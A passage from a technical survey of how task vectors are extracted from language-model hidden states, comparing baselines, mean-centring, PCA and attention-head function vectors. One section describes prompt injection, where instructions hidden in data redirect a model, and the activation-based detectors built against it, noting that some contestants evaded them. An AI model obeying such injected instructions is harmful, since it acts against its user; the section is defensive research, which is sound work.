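Todd and colleagues tested this without subtracting a baseline. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts with antonym demonstrations, then added the average to the last token's state on zero-shot prompts. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time. In their main comparison, they added the average at layer 9 and tested six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, countries' capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. Accuracy was only 9.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent with no vector.

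On prompts with shuffled labels, the same raw averages raised accuracy from 39.1 to 79.5 percent. They must therefore contain considerable information about the tasks, and something other than a lack of that information must limit their effect on the bare query.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, offer an explanation. The hidden states of language models are not spread evenly around zero. They share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen and colleagues write the states recorded on a set of example texts as

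$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the behaviour that the examples have in common, $b$ is the model's general offset and $v_i$ is noise specific to one example. Averaging over many examples removes the noise and leaves $\alpha f + b$, where $\alpha$ is the average of the $\alpha_i$. The average state over a sample of ordinary training text is approximately $b$, and subtracting it leaves $\alpha f$. They call this mean-centring.

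Their clearest evidence for the offset comes from averaging the states of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then using the logit lens to find the words closest to each average. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious".

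The offset may also explain why adding a raw average has so little effect. The edited state already contains $b$, so the sum contains $2b + \alpha f$. A transformer normalises the scale of a state before each layer, so when $b$ is the largest part, doubling it roughly halves the weight of everything else, including the task and the query. A prompt with shuffled labels already provides the format and the possible answers, so a weakened task signal may be enough there.

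Jorgensen and colleagues tested mean-centring on the same six tasks in GPT-J, with the same data and scoring. At layer 15, the raw averages scored 29.2 percent and the centred ones 45.7 percent. Most of the gain came from capitals and French translation, and the other four tasks improved only slightly. The raw score is about three times the 9.5 percent in the original comparison, most likely because the layer was different. A reader who saw only the earlier score would attribute too much of the failure to the missing subtraction.

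Centring doesn't help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the offset is most pronounced, but their layer-by-layer measurements of the offset didn't predict where it helped. The noise assumption is also doubtful for prompts with demonstrations, because they all share a format, which averaging preserves. Subtracting the mean of ordinary text removes none of this format, so $f$ contains both the task and the format. Todd and colleagues' own method, which sums the outputs of selected attention heads, works better than the raw average.

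### Choosing the baseline

Each baseline leaves something different in $\Delta h$.

| Uninformative context | What should largely cancel | What stays in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, averaged | General offset | Task, set of labels, format, token identity |
| Bare query | General offset, token identity, the query | Task, set of labels, effects of earlier demonstrations and of position |
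| Demonstrations with shuffled labels | All of the above except the task | The pairing of inputs and outputs, less whatever the model can guess from wrong pairs |
| Demonstrations of other tasks, averaged | General offset, token identity, format, position | Whatever sets the task apart, including its kind of input and its labels |
| Another task on the same input | Nearly everything the two prompts share | The change from one task to the other |

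The bare query is the easiest choice, but it leaves the format and the set of labels in the vector.

Shuffled labels should cancel both, but the subtraction then also removes whatever the model infers about the task from the wrong pairs. How much it infers depends on the model. Llama 2 70B scores 52.3 percent on Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts, compared with 8.2 percent on the query alone, while GPT-J scores 39.1 percent on the shuffled prompts. Some of this accuracy probably reflects knowledge of the task, though not all of it does, so subtracting the same baseline may remove more task information from one model than from another.

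A stricter baseline can lower injection accuracy even if it yields a purer encoding of the task. A zero-shot prompt doesn't indicate that the answer should be a single word in another language. A vector from the bare-query baseline can supply this format along with the rule, whereas a vector from the shuffled-label baseline may contain only the rule. Injecting the second vector into a shuffled-label prompt, which already provides the format, would be a fairer test.

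With other tasks as the baseline, the result depends on which tasks they are. Let $t_k$ be the task part for task $k$ and $\bar t$ the average over all $K$ tasks in the collection. Subtracting the average of the other tasks gives

$$t_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} t_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(t_k - \bar t)$$

This is the difference from the overall average, scaled up slightly. If most of the collection consists of translation tasks, the vector for French loses much of "translate" and keeps "into French rather than German". It might then fail when injected into a zero-shot prompt, even though the model encodes the task well. A vector for French computed from a collection of otherwise unrelated tasks would keep both parts.

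Prompts that give the task as an instruction need different baselines, since there are no labels to shuffle. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) replaces each instruction with three kinds of uninformative text, including Wikipedia passages and what the paper calls equiprobable token sequences. No single text is the obvious opposite of an instruction, so the paper averages over the three kinds. It uses these baselines to measure the effects of attention heads, not to subtract hidden states, but a baseline for subtraction is hard to choose for the same reason.

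The most controlled comparison keeps the input fixed and changes only the task. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, did this with instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the number 3, for example, Shan recorded one state when the prompt asked for the next number and another when it asked for the previous number, then subtracted the first from the second. Shan then added this difference to the model's state while the prompt asked for the letter after "i". If the difference encodes the change from "next" to "previous", probability should move from "j" to "h".

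This tests additivity more severely than an averaged vector does, because the difference comes from one input and has to work on another that uses a different set of symbols. Shan compared it with differences for the wrong operation and with 32 random directions of the same length. Of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations fixed in advance, only the one in this example passed on both halves of the data. The low count partly reflects how rarely the model did the underlying tasks reliably enough for a test. It did so in only 12 combinations in the first half, of which five passed, and in six in the second, of which three passed. The evidence comes from a single model and a single author, and it shows that a difference from one input can work on another, but not that differences usually do.

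### Detecting a change of task

The same subtraction can be used to read a model's state without changing it. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) apply it to detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a text that the model should treat only as data. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a request to do something else. They call a departure from the user's task "task drift" and their detector TaskTracker.

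TaskTracker records the last token's state twice, once with only the user's task in the prompt and once with the external text added. A fixed template around both prompts instructs the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, though the detector never uses the model's answer. (In preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, single-layer probes worked as well without the template.) A logistic regression then classifies the difference between the two states as clean or poisoned. Because the baseline contains the user's task, the difference should show what the external text has added to it.

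Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious instructions, jailbreaks and coding requests. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. At the best layer they list, the AUC was between 0.994 and 0.999 for six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

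A difference between two states also reflects the topic, length and style of the text that came in between, and a classifier could exploit any of these. It could also merely be detecting questions. In a test of this possibility, the poisoned texts told the model to answer a question about the paragraph, while the clean texts contained the same question as ordinary prose, followed by its answer. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUC was 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7, but at least 0.989 at layers 15, 23 and 31. Differences at the later layers can therefore be used to distinguish an instruction from a question that is just part of the text.

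It is less clear whether the detector measures drift. Its companion method, a small network that computes a distance from the two states, gave similar distances whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction. But when Mixtral was asked to summarise conversations full of instructions, stronger warnings to ignore them reduced the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level of clean text. The signal seems to depend on what the model identifies as an instruction rather than on what it then does. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open whether the states encode the meaning of the tasks or something more structural about where instructions occur.

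The AUC fell to 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, with long documents, several languages and unusual encodings. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, later collected attacks on a simulated email assistant from 839 contestants. With a threshold that gave no false alarms on synthetic emails, TaskTracker caught 76.1 to 94.9 percent of the attacks from the first phase and 89.6 to 99.8 percent of those from the second, depending on the model that supplied the states. Classifiers that read only the text caught 42.5 to 67.8 percent across the two phases. Some contestants did get past TaskTracker. It may also raise more false alarms on real mail than on synthetic emails, because real mail contains many legitimate instructions.

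*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) examines probes that read a single state, without subtraction, and shows how much results can depend on the comparison. In the standard test, a classifier that saw only positions and text lengths reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same conversation without the injection. In applications they had been trained on, the standard probes wrongly flagged a median of 80 percent of those clean moments. Using a different linear classifier and adding matched clean cases, harmless text in the attack's format, and plain-text attacks to the training data reduced this to 17 percent.

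Kale and Vishwanath note that TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison holds the conversation fixed, which should remove much of the information about position. But the new text still varies. In TaskTracker's training data, a poisoned text can be longer than a clean one because it contains an extra instruction, and subtracting the earlier state doesn't remove that difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues included longer, multi-paragraph texts in their test set to rule out length as the explanation. A harmless passage of the same length and format, inserted at the same point, would be the closer equivalent of shuffled labels.

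## Taking the principal direction of many differences

A difference vector from one pair of prompts contains information about the particular demonstrations and query as well as the task. Averaging many differences is the simplest way to reduce this prompt-specific information. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Yang and colleagues use PCA in one of their extractions. They took the idea from Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that the principal direction of the differences aligns closely with the task.

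### From many differences to one vector

1. Run $N$ prompts that demonstrate the same task with different demonstrations and queries. At one layer, subtract the uninformative state from the task token's state each time, which gives $\Delta h_1, \ldots, \Delta h_N$.
2. Find the unit vector $v$ for which $\sum_i (v \cdot \Delta h_i)^2$ is largest.
3. Choose between $v$ and $-v$, and choose a strength $\alpha$.
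4. In the new run, add $\alpha v$ to the task token's state $h$ and rescale the sum to the old length:

$$h' = \|h\| \, \frac{h + \alpha v}{\|h + \alpha v\|}$$

A simple model shows why this might remove noise. Suppose that

$$\Delta h_i = a_i u + \varepsilon_i$$

where $u$ is the task's direction, $a_i$ is how strongly prompt $i$ evokes the task, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Over many prompts, the average of $(v \cdot \Delta h_i)^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[a^2](v \cdot u)^2 + \sigma^2$. The noise adds the same amount whatever $v$ is, so the maximum is at $v = u$.

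The plain average would also find $u$ here, because its noise shrinks as $N$ grows. PCA has an advantage only if the $a_i$ differ in sign, since they then cancel in the average but not in the squares. With a sensible baseline and a single task, the signs should rarely differ.

PCA can return the wrong direction when the noise is not equal in all directions. For example, if half the queries are fruits and half are animals, the differences may vary mostly along a direction that separates fruits from animals. When that variation is larger than the task's contribution, PCA returns the fruit-animal direction instead of the task direction, whereas averaging largely cancels the variation. PCA is also more sensitive to outliers than averaging, because a difference that is twice as long counts four times as much in the sum of squares.

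### What centring removes

Standard PCA subtracts the mean from the data before finding a direction, but step 2 above does not. This choice can completely change the resulting direction. For example, in a state with two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the query, four differences might be $(3, 2)$, $(3, -2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$.

| Method | Vectors it works on | Result |
|---|---|---|
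| Average | the four differences | (3, 0) |
| PCA without centring | the four differences | (1, 0) |
| PCA with centring | (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Without centring, the squares add up to 36 along the first number and 10 along the second, so PCA returns the direction of the mean. With centring, the first number is zero in every difference, so PCA returns the direction of the second number, which contains no information about the task. This direction accounts for all of the remaining variance, so a high share of explained variance is not evidence that a principal direction encodes the task.

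Even without centring, PCA can fail to return the direction of the average difference. If the second numbers were twice as large, their squares would add up to 40, and PCA without centring would also return $(0, 1)$, even though the average would still be $(3, 0)$.

Both kinds of PCA return a weighted sum of the differences, $v \propto \sum_i w_i \Delta h_i$. Without centring, $w_i$ is the projection of $\Delta h_i$ onto $v$, so prompts with larger projections count more. With centring, the weights always sum to zero (here they are 2, −2, 1 and −1), so the sum subtracts some prompts' differences from others'. This cancels whatever all the prompts share, which is what a task vector is supposed to contain. Centred PCA can still find the task if the prompts evoke it to very different degrees, for example because some have one demonstration and others have ten.

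Centring also cancels the baseline if the experimenter subtracts the same baseline state from every prompt's state. PCA then gives the same direction for the differences as for the original states. In the main prompt format of Yang and colleagues' small models, the baseline is the same for every query, so subtracting it had no effect on the direction if they centred the differences. They don't state whether they did, or how they chose the direction's sign.

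A method's name is also an unreliable guide to whether it removes the mean difference. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, offers a "Center PCA" that subtracts the midpoint of each pair of states from both states. This leaves $+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta h_i$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta h_i$, which are symmetric around zero, so the result is the same as for uncentred PCA of the differences. Its "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences directly, but the formula does not show whether their mean is subtracted first.

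He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, measured how much centring loses in real models. They computed differences between the states of unwanted and wanted answers, and asked how much of the mean difference $\mu$ lies in the span of the first $r$ centred components, $V_r$:

$$q_\mu(r) = \frac{\|V_r^\top \mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

On a test of whether a model calls a tool only when it needs one, eight components captured 79.6 percent in Gemma-3-4B, 62.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and 43.0 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Four components captured 37.4 percent in Llama. When He and colleagues replaced one of Llama's eight components with the mean direction, accuracy rose from 65.6 to 66.8 percent, and the model kept 97.5 percent of the necessary tool calls, up from 94.0 percent.

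They suggest that the mean encodes the switch to calling a tool, while the centred components encode which tool and which arguments. An in-context task could divide the same way, with the rule in the mean and the particular words in the variation around it. He and colleagues centre by default to reduce the influence of response format and tone, which all their pairs share. Centring is reasonable if the shared part is mostly format, but for a task vector it also discards the rule.

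### Sign, length and rescaling

PCA can't distinguish $v$ from $-v$, and adding the wrong one pushes the model away from the task. EasySteer projects the states with and without the desired property onto $v$ and flips the sign if the states with it have the lower average. This checks whether $v$ points the same way as the mean difference, so it fails when the mean difference has no component along $v$. In the centred example, the mean's projection onto $(0, 1)$ is zero, so with real data noise would determine the sign.

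The principal direction $(1, 0)$ also loses the length of the average $(3, 0)$, which reflects how far the demonstrations moved the state. The experimenter therefore has to search for a strength.

Rescaling solves a different problem, which is that adding the vector can make the state longer. Suppose the new state is $(1, -2)$ and the experimenter adds $3v = (3, 0)$. The sum $(4, -2)$ is twice as long as the original state, so rescaling turns it into $(2, -1)$. The next layer receives nearly the same input with or without rescaling, because the proportions are unchanged and a transformer normalises the state before each layer. But with rescaling, that layer adds its output to a shorter state, so later outputs outweigh the injected task and the query more quickly. Rescaling also doesn't preserve the query when $\alpha$ is large, since the state then points almost entirely along $v$ whatever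 its length.

### One direction across all layers

The method of Liu and colleagues, the in-context vector, is broader than the version above. Yang and colleagues report that it applies PCA to hidden states concatenated across all layers, and that its original setting was the alignment of ordinary text, where the model reads the two texts of a pair separately. For a model with $L$ layers, each pair gives one long difference:

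$$D_i = [\Delta h_i^{1}, \Delta h_i^{2}, \ldots, \Delta h_i^{L}]$$

The principal direction of the $D_i$ splits into one piece per layer, $v = [v^1, \ldots, v^L]$, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a layer, and the method can in principle find a task whose encoding builds up across several layers. But $v$ as a whole has length one, so PCA also sets how much weight each layer gets. Layers with large differences will dominate, and hidden states usually grow longer with depth. A small but decisive difference in an early layer could therefore get almost no weight.

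Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to text classification in *Implicit In-Context Learning*. They treated the text or question in each demonstration as the negative example and its answer as the positive one. For a film review, the difference would be the state for its label ("positive" or "negative") minus the state for the review. They describe these pairs and the choice of strength, but not the PCA step.

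If that step removes the mean, it removes the change from reviews to labels, which is common to all pairs, and leaves the difference between the two labels. The leading direction might then separate "positive" from "negative", and adding it would favour the same label on every review.

Li and colleagues tuned the injection strength by hand for each of nine datasets, first over values from 0.0001 to 1 and then more finely between 0.01 and 0.1. The best value was 0.02 for six datasets but 0.0001, or 200 times weaker, for the news dataset AG News. The tuned method improved on the bare query on average. When Yang and colleagues tried PCA across all layers in their small models, the result was close to random.

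### Comparison with the plain average

Researchers were already using PCA of differences to steer models towards general behaviours, such as refusing requests. Zou and colleagues used it in 2023 in representation engineering, a way to read and change a model's behaviour through directions in its activations. *Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit for steering, builds on their method and uses PCA by default, but also offers the mean difference.

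Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for the mean difference. They look for the single vector $v$ that moves each state without the behaviour, $h_-$, closest to its counterpart with the behaviour, $h_+$. With $\mu$ as the mean of the differences $\Delta h = h_+ - h_-$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta h - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\Delta h - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu - v\|^2$$

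The first term doesn't depend on $v$, so the best choice is $v = \mu$. This result holds for any set of vectors with a finite mean, so it doesn't show that $\mu$ has the best effect on a language model's behaviour. Later layers may respond strongly to a small component and not at all to a large one.

PCA without centring solves a related problem. It allows each example its own strength $a_i$ and finds the direction $v$ that minimises $\sum_i \|\Delta h_i - a_i v\|^2$. The separate strengths improve the fit to the recorded differences, but the experimenter doesn't know the right $a_i$ for a new query and normally injects the vector at the same strength each time.

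Im and Li also point out that in the ideal case, where all the differences are equal, the first principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance. This is true only if the differences are centred first, since PCA without centring would return exactly the right direction.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. Each pair combined one question with two different answer letters. All methods added their vector at layer 13, with a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 chosen on a validation set. Accuracy averaged 74.9 percent with the mean difference and 53.4 percent with PCA. The gap ranged from 6 points on survival instinct and wealth-seeking to 48 points on self-awareness.

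Length may explain part of this gap. Im and Li scale the PCA vector to length one, so even the largest multiplier moves the state by only three units, but they don't rescale the mean difference. On refusal, the model scored 64 percent whether they added or subtracted the PCA vector, compared with 90 percent when they added the mean difference and 20 percent when they subtracted it. Either a wrong direction or a vector that is too short could produce that result. On corrigibility, the behaviour they plotted, the vector from their classifier-based method had a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. That method's accuracy averaged only 56.9 percent over all seven behaviours.

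The same plot gives better evidence about direction. The states with and without corrigible answers separated along the mean-difference vector, but the difference between them was nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector.

The mean difference's larger effect is also a drawback on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer. It reduced that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, whereas the effect of PCA ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 6. A vector that moves a state all the way from one behaviour to another can overshoot if the state already matches the target behaviour.

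He et al. compared the two methods in a way that reduced the effect of vector length. They scaled both the mean difference and the principal direction to length one, and searched the same layers and strengths for both methods. They used centred PCA.

| Model and task | No steering (%) | Mean difference (%) | Centred PCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, over-refusal | 60.6 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
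| Qwen3-4B, sycophancy | 37.8 | 45.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, tool use | 52.0 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, over-refusal | 65.7 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy | 25.3 | 25.9 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tool use | 63.2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal | 85.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sycophancy | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.5 |

The mean difference does better in five of the nine comparisons and PCA in three, with an average gap of 1.3 points. The mean difference has the only two clear wins, of 5.7 and 6.3 points. But in most comparisons neither vector moved the model far from its unsteered score, so these results provide little evidence about which direction is better. He and colleagues used both methods as baselines for their own, so the results may not show either at its best.

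Neither study used in-context tasks, and neither reports a score that is clearly for uncentred PCA. Their results still favour the average as the default, since it keeps the shared part, the sign and the length, and no result here shows a consistent advantage for PCA. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check, the cosine similarity between each difference and the mean. In the four-vector example, the values are 0.83 and 0.95. When all the similarities are high, uncentred PCA and the average point in nearly the same direction, so PCA adds little. When many are low, the two methods may give different directions, but a single direction is then probably a poor summary of the differences.

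### PCA as a picture

Researchers also use PCA to plot hidden states. These plots usually combine states from several tasks, so their axes show how the tasks differ from one another. Extracting a task vector instead means applying PCA to differences from one task, to find what distinguishes that task from no task.

Yang and colleagues plotted the states of three linear functions in a three-layer model. Without an arrow between input and output, the states began to cluster by function after the second layer, although the clusters overlapped considerably. With the arrow, the states of the three functions were nearly identical. The plots agreed with the injection test, which also detected a task encoding only without the arrow. The two methods can disagree, because clusters may come from the inputs alone, and a direction that strongly affects the output may vary too little to appear among the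 first two components.

A plot can still show how stable an encoding is. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, plotted how far demonstrations moved a state from its zero-shot position, using 50 different sets of demonstrations for each of eight relations. The points were widely scattered with one demonstration and moved closer together as the number of demonstrations rose to ten, with most of the change between one and four. Prompts with several demonstrations should therefore give less noisy differences, whichever method combines them.

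### When a task needs several dimensions

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) tested whether keeping several principal components works better than keeping one, using a model that describes images. Four components worked slightly better than one, but the differences were small, so the final method uses one.

Tang and colleagues start from a linear model in which the answer to an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$ and each task has its own $w$. All the tasks lie in a subspace with few dimensions:

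$$w = U\beta$$

The columns of $U$ are $r$ fixed directions, and $\beta$ gives a task's position along them. Given $U$, a learner has to estimate only $r$ numbers from the demonstrations, however many dimensions $x$ has. For ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such a model, the paper proves that the prediction is the sum of an estimate within the subspace and a leakage term from outside it. The proof suggests an experiment, though it doesn't establish that a language model works this way.

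One study took 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, and recorded Llama-3-8B's states at layer 30 after twelve demonstrations. It then looked for the directions along which the states vary together with the targets. PCA of differences, by contrast, uses no targets, so it would also select large variation unrelated to the answer. Between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions accounted for 98 percent of the shared variation.

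To test the subspace, they ran each query once with correct demonstrations and once with demonstrations that broke the relation, for example through shuffled labels. They then added the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, with $P$ as the projection onto it:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

| What they patched | Dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap restored |
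|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0 | 0% |
| The whole state | 4,096 | 65.5 | 98.1% |
| The learned subspace | 73 | 60.5 | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0 | 0% |

With correct demonstrations, the model scored 66.0 percent. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used the subspace to switch the model from one relation to another. This succeeded in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent with no patch, 3.3 percent for a subspace from an unrelated task and 2.3 percent for a random subspace of the same size, so the size of the intervention can't explain the effect.

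The subspace may encode the answer rather than the rule, because the patch comes from a clean run with the same query as the corrupted one, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. The subspace's 73 dimensions also suggest this. The method can't find more directions than the targets have columns, so the targets must have distinguished more than the 34 relations.

The 73 dimensions also belong to the whole family of relations, so each relation could still have a single vector. Together, 34 such vectors would span up to 34 dimensions.

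A subspace is also harder to inject than a vector, because it doesn't specify how far to move along each of its directions. Tang et al. take those amounts from a run on the same query with demonstrations, which aren't available in a zero-shot test. He et al. instead rescale the part of the current state that already lies in their subspace, $h' = h - \alpha V V^\top h$. This gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$, so the sign no longer matters. But it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the state already contains, and on a query without demonstrations the state may contain very little of the task.

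## Summing the outputs of selected attention heads

The methods described so far extract the task from a whole hidden state, which is the sum of everything the model has added to one token. Todd and colleagues use the outputs of individual attention heads, because only attention heads can bring information about the demonstrations to the last token. They measure how much each head's output helps the model do the task, then add up the average outputs of the most helpful heads. They call this sum a function vector.

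### From single heads to one vector

The prompts contain ten demonstrations, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. The model predicts the answer from the last token, after the final "A:".

1. Run the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for task $t$, all of which it answers correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, average the output at the last token:

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

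2. Run the model on a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels, and replace the output of this one head with $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

3. Average this gain over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over all tasks, and rank the heads by the result.
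4. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of top-ranked heads. The function vector is the sum of the outputs from step 1 over these heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

For example, suppose the model gives "Yellow" a probability of 0.10 after "Corn" when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. If replacing one head's output with its average over correctly labelled colour prompts raises the probability to 0.14, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.04. The largest average effect of any head in real models is similar in size, about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

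The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. To test the vector $v_t$, Todd and colleagues add it to the last token's state at one layer. They don't search for a strength at which to add it, because the heads' outputs determine its length.

The shuffled prompts affect only the choice of heads. Nothing is subtracted from the heads' outputs, so if a chosen head also provides the answer format or the set of labels, this information stays in the function vector.

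### Which heads carry the task

In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levels off at about ten heads out of 448, though a few tasks continue to improve with more. Todd and colleagues therefore sum the outputs of ten heads in GPT-J and use more in larger models, such as 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. Both are about 2 percent of the model's heads.

Most of the ten heads selected in GPT-J are in the early-middle layers. From the last token, they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "Red" and "Green". A copied hidden state can show that information about the task has reached the arrow by some layer, but it can't show which components moved it there or which tokens they took it from.

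Three of the ten heads also behave as induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Todd and colleagues tested for this with sequences of repeated random tokens. Several of the other heads attend to the demonstration outputs in a prompt but don't show the induction pattern on random tokens, so simple copying is unlikely to explain the behavior of all ten heads.

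The heads also seem fairly general. Todd and colleagues ranked them only on tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as translation, but the resulting vectors also improved performance on tasks where the model has to select a word from the query, such as picking out the one fruit in a list of animals.

The method discards the order in which the heads act. One of GPT-J's ten selected heads is in layer 24, but its average output goes into the sum that the experimenter adds at layer 9. An ordinary run never contains this sum at that point. As a check, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer. In GPT-J, this worked about as well on most of the six tasks tested, worse on French translation and better on past tense.

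### Accuracy after injection

The main comparison uses the same six tasks, and the same depth for the injection, as the test of raw averages described earlier.

| Model and tasks | Heads summed | Shuffled labels, without → with vector (%) | Bare query, without → with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 tasks | 10 | 39.1 → 90.8 | 5.5 → 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 6 tasks | 50 | 32.5 → 90.7 | 6.7 → 57.1 |
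| Llama 2 70B, 6 tasks | 100 | 52.3 → 96.5 | 8.2 → 83.8 |
| GPT-J, 34 further tasks | 10 | with vector: 80.4 | with vector: 46.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 further tasks | 100 | with vector: 93.0 | with vector: 74.2 |

These scores count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. When Todd and colleagues removed this filter for GPT-J, they found very similar results, with small drops on a few tasks.

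The function vector does much better than the average of the whole hidden state, which reaches only 9.5 percent at the same layer. Part of the advantage probably comes from leaving out the token's initial vector and all feed-forward outputs, so that the sum perhaps contains little of the general offset. Jorgensen and colleagues reached 45.7 percent by mean-centring, so the benefit of selecting heads is closer to 12 points than to 48, although the layers differ.

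The averages also obscure failures on individual tasks. In GPT-J, the vectors have little effect on four of the additional tasks: giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, naming an athlete's sport, and changing a word's first letter to lower case.

Function vectors are fairly robust to a change of format. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts in the "Q:" and "A:" template and injected them into GPT-J prompts with 20 other templates, such as "input:" and "output:". Bare-query accuracy rose from 6.2 to 40.0 percent on average, compared with 57.5 percent in the original template. Accuracy varied considerably between templates, so part of the vector may be specific to the original format.

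The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gives the antonym of x 1.5 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 percent with it. With the vector, it gives the antonym 52.7 percent of the time even when the sentence asks for a synonym. But accuracy depends on the wording. The past-tense vector's accuracy is 67.2 percent after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' and only 16.1 percent after "When I think of x, I usually".

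The scoring is more lenient here than in the main comparison. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens (ten for capitals). The experimenters also add the vector again at every new token, which may explain why GPT-J, with the French vector, sometimes translates the word correctly and then continues the whole text in French. Alternatively, the vector may encode "French" more broadly than the demonstrations require.

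In all of the models, the effect is strongest when the vector is added at an early or middle layer and falls to nearly zero at late layers. The vector therefore seems to trigger computations in the layers that follow. If it only made certain output words more likely, adding it late should work at least as well.

### What the ranking can miss

If a feed-forward network at the last token combines several heads' outputs into a clearer encoding of the task, the function vector leaves that encoding out. The method also changes heads only at the last token. Earlier heads may work out the relation between "Apple" and "Red" while the model processes the demonstrations, and the ranking would then identify the heads that fetch the result but not the ones that computed it.

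Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only together. Suppose one head provides "translate", another provides "French", and the model needs both to answer correctly. Restoring either head alone would change nothing, so both would rank low. If two heads instead provide the same information, and either one alone restores the answer, both rank high and the sum contains that information twice.

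Averaging over tasks lowers the rank of specialised heads. In GPT-J, the average covers 18 tasks. A head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.36 on one task and has no effect on the others gets an average of 0.02, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.03 on every task. Todd and colleagues report that the most important heads are fairly consistent across tasks, which makes this less of a problem. Ranking the heads separately for each task would avoid it, but each ranking would use fewer prompts and be noisier.

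The ranking of heads also depends on how their effect is measured. Todd and colleagues use differences in probability, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.010 counts slightly less than a rise from 0.40 to 0.41. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, use differences in log probability for a similar patching experiment. On that scale, the first rise is 2.3 and the second is 0.02. A head that raises an answer's probability from very low to low could therefore rank near the top by log probability but far down by probability.

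There is also no sharp boundary between the tenth head and the eleventh. A permutation test could replace the judgement about where accuracy levels off. Xu and colleagues use one for a related choice, the number of dimensions in a subspace that a model's middle and late layers share. For attention heads, such a test could work as follows:

1. Randomly flip the sign of each prompt's effect, and compute every head's average effect again.
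2. Record the largest average among all the heads.
3. Repeat this many times, and keep the heads whose real average exceeds 95 percent of the recorded maxima.

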